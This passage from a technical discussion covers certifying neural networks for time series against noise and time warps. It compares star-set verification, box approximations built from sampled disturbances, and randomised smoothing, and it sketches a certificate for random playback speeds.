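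For the battery, the network's estimate had to stay within 5% of the true charge at each of 100 moments. When noise could affect all five measured quantities, the network met this requirement at every moment with 1% noise and at none with 2.5%. Verification with noise in one quantity took about 0.7 seconds when the noise affected a single time step and 21 seconds when it affected all 30. For the engine, which has 17 measured quantities, the case with noise in every quantity at every time step was omitted because it took too long.

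These demands arise because each noisy sample has its own variable, which a warp does not need. The method, which Pal and colleagues used only for noise, represents a set of signals as a star, which is a central signal plus adjustable multiples of other signals, with linear limits on the multiples. The family from the small example is a star with the centre (0, 2, 4, 0) and a single adjustable multiple of (0, 1, −2, 0). This describes the family exactly, without a box or an added network. Larger displacements need a new star each time a reading position passes a stored sample, so the number of stars could become a problem for long recordings.

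Longuet and colleagues used a simpler method for their satellite data, because their verifier could not analyse the software that turns each recording into a histogram. They disturbed each recording ten times, computed the ten histograms and verified the box around them. As they acknowledge, this box can miss histograms that the disturbance could produce and include others that it could not. A tester could do the same with ten random warps, but this would not prove robustness to the whole family. If the ten values of z in the small example all lay between 0.1 and 0.9, the box would miss both the original signal and the full warp.

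### Randomising the warp instead of the values

Randomised smoothing scales to large networks because it treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies it to networks for large photographs, which exact verifiers could not handle. However, the guarantees are only probabilistic, and they apply to a majority vote of the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies the method to time series, but it adds noise to the values and certifies an ℓ2 ball rather than a family of warps.

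*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) comes closer to handling changes in timing. It adapts a method for images that treats each sample's value as an amount of material and measures a change by how much material moves and how far. The smoothing adds noise to these movements. Moving material keeps the total constant, but a warp usually changes it. For example, a delay that turns (0, 3, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 3, 1) lowers the total from 5 to 4. The certificate therefore covers a different set of signals from those that warps produce.

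A more direct method would randomise the warp itself. Suppose the software labels many copies of a recording, each played at a random speed whose logarithm is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, and takes a majority vote. If it can show that at least 97.7% of all such copies would receive the same label, the usual formula gives a radius of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the logarithm of the speed. The vote would then stay the same at every constant speed from 0.67 to 1.49 times normal. Researchers have published similar certificates for rotations and other changes to images, but there seem to be none yet for warped time series.

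The calculation requires that applying one warp and then another give a third warp in the same family, whose parameter is the sum of the first two. Few families have this property. Steady changes of speed have it if the parameter is the logarithm of the speed, since speeds of 1.2 and 1.1 combine to 1.32 and their logarithms add. Sinusoidal warps do not, because applying one after another generally gives a warp that is no longer sinusoidal. Even for steady speeds, the property holds only approximately on stored data, because interpolating a recording twice blurs it more than interpolating it once. A valid certificate would have to include a bound on that error.
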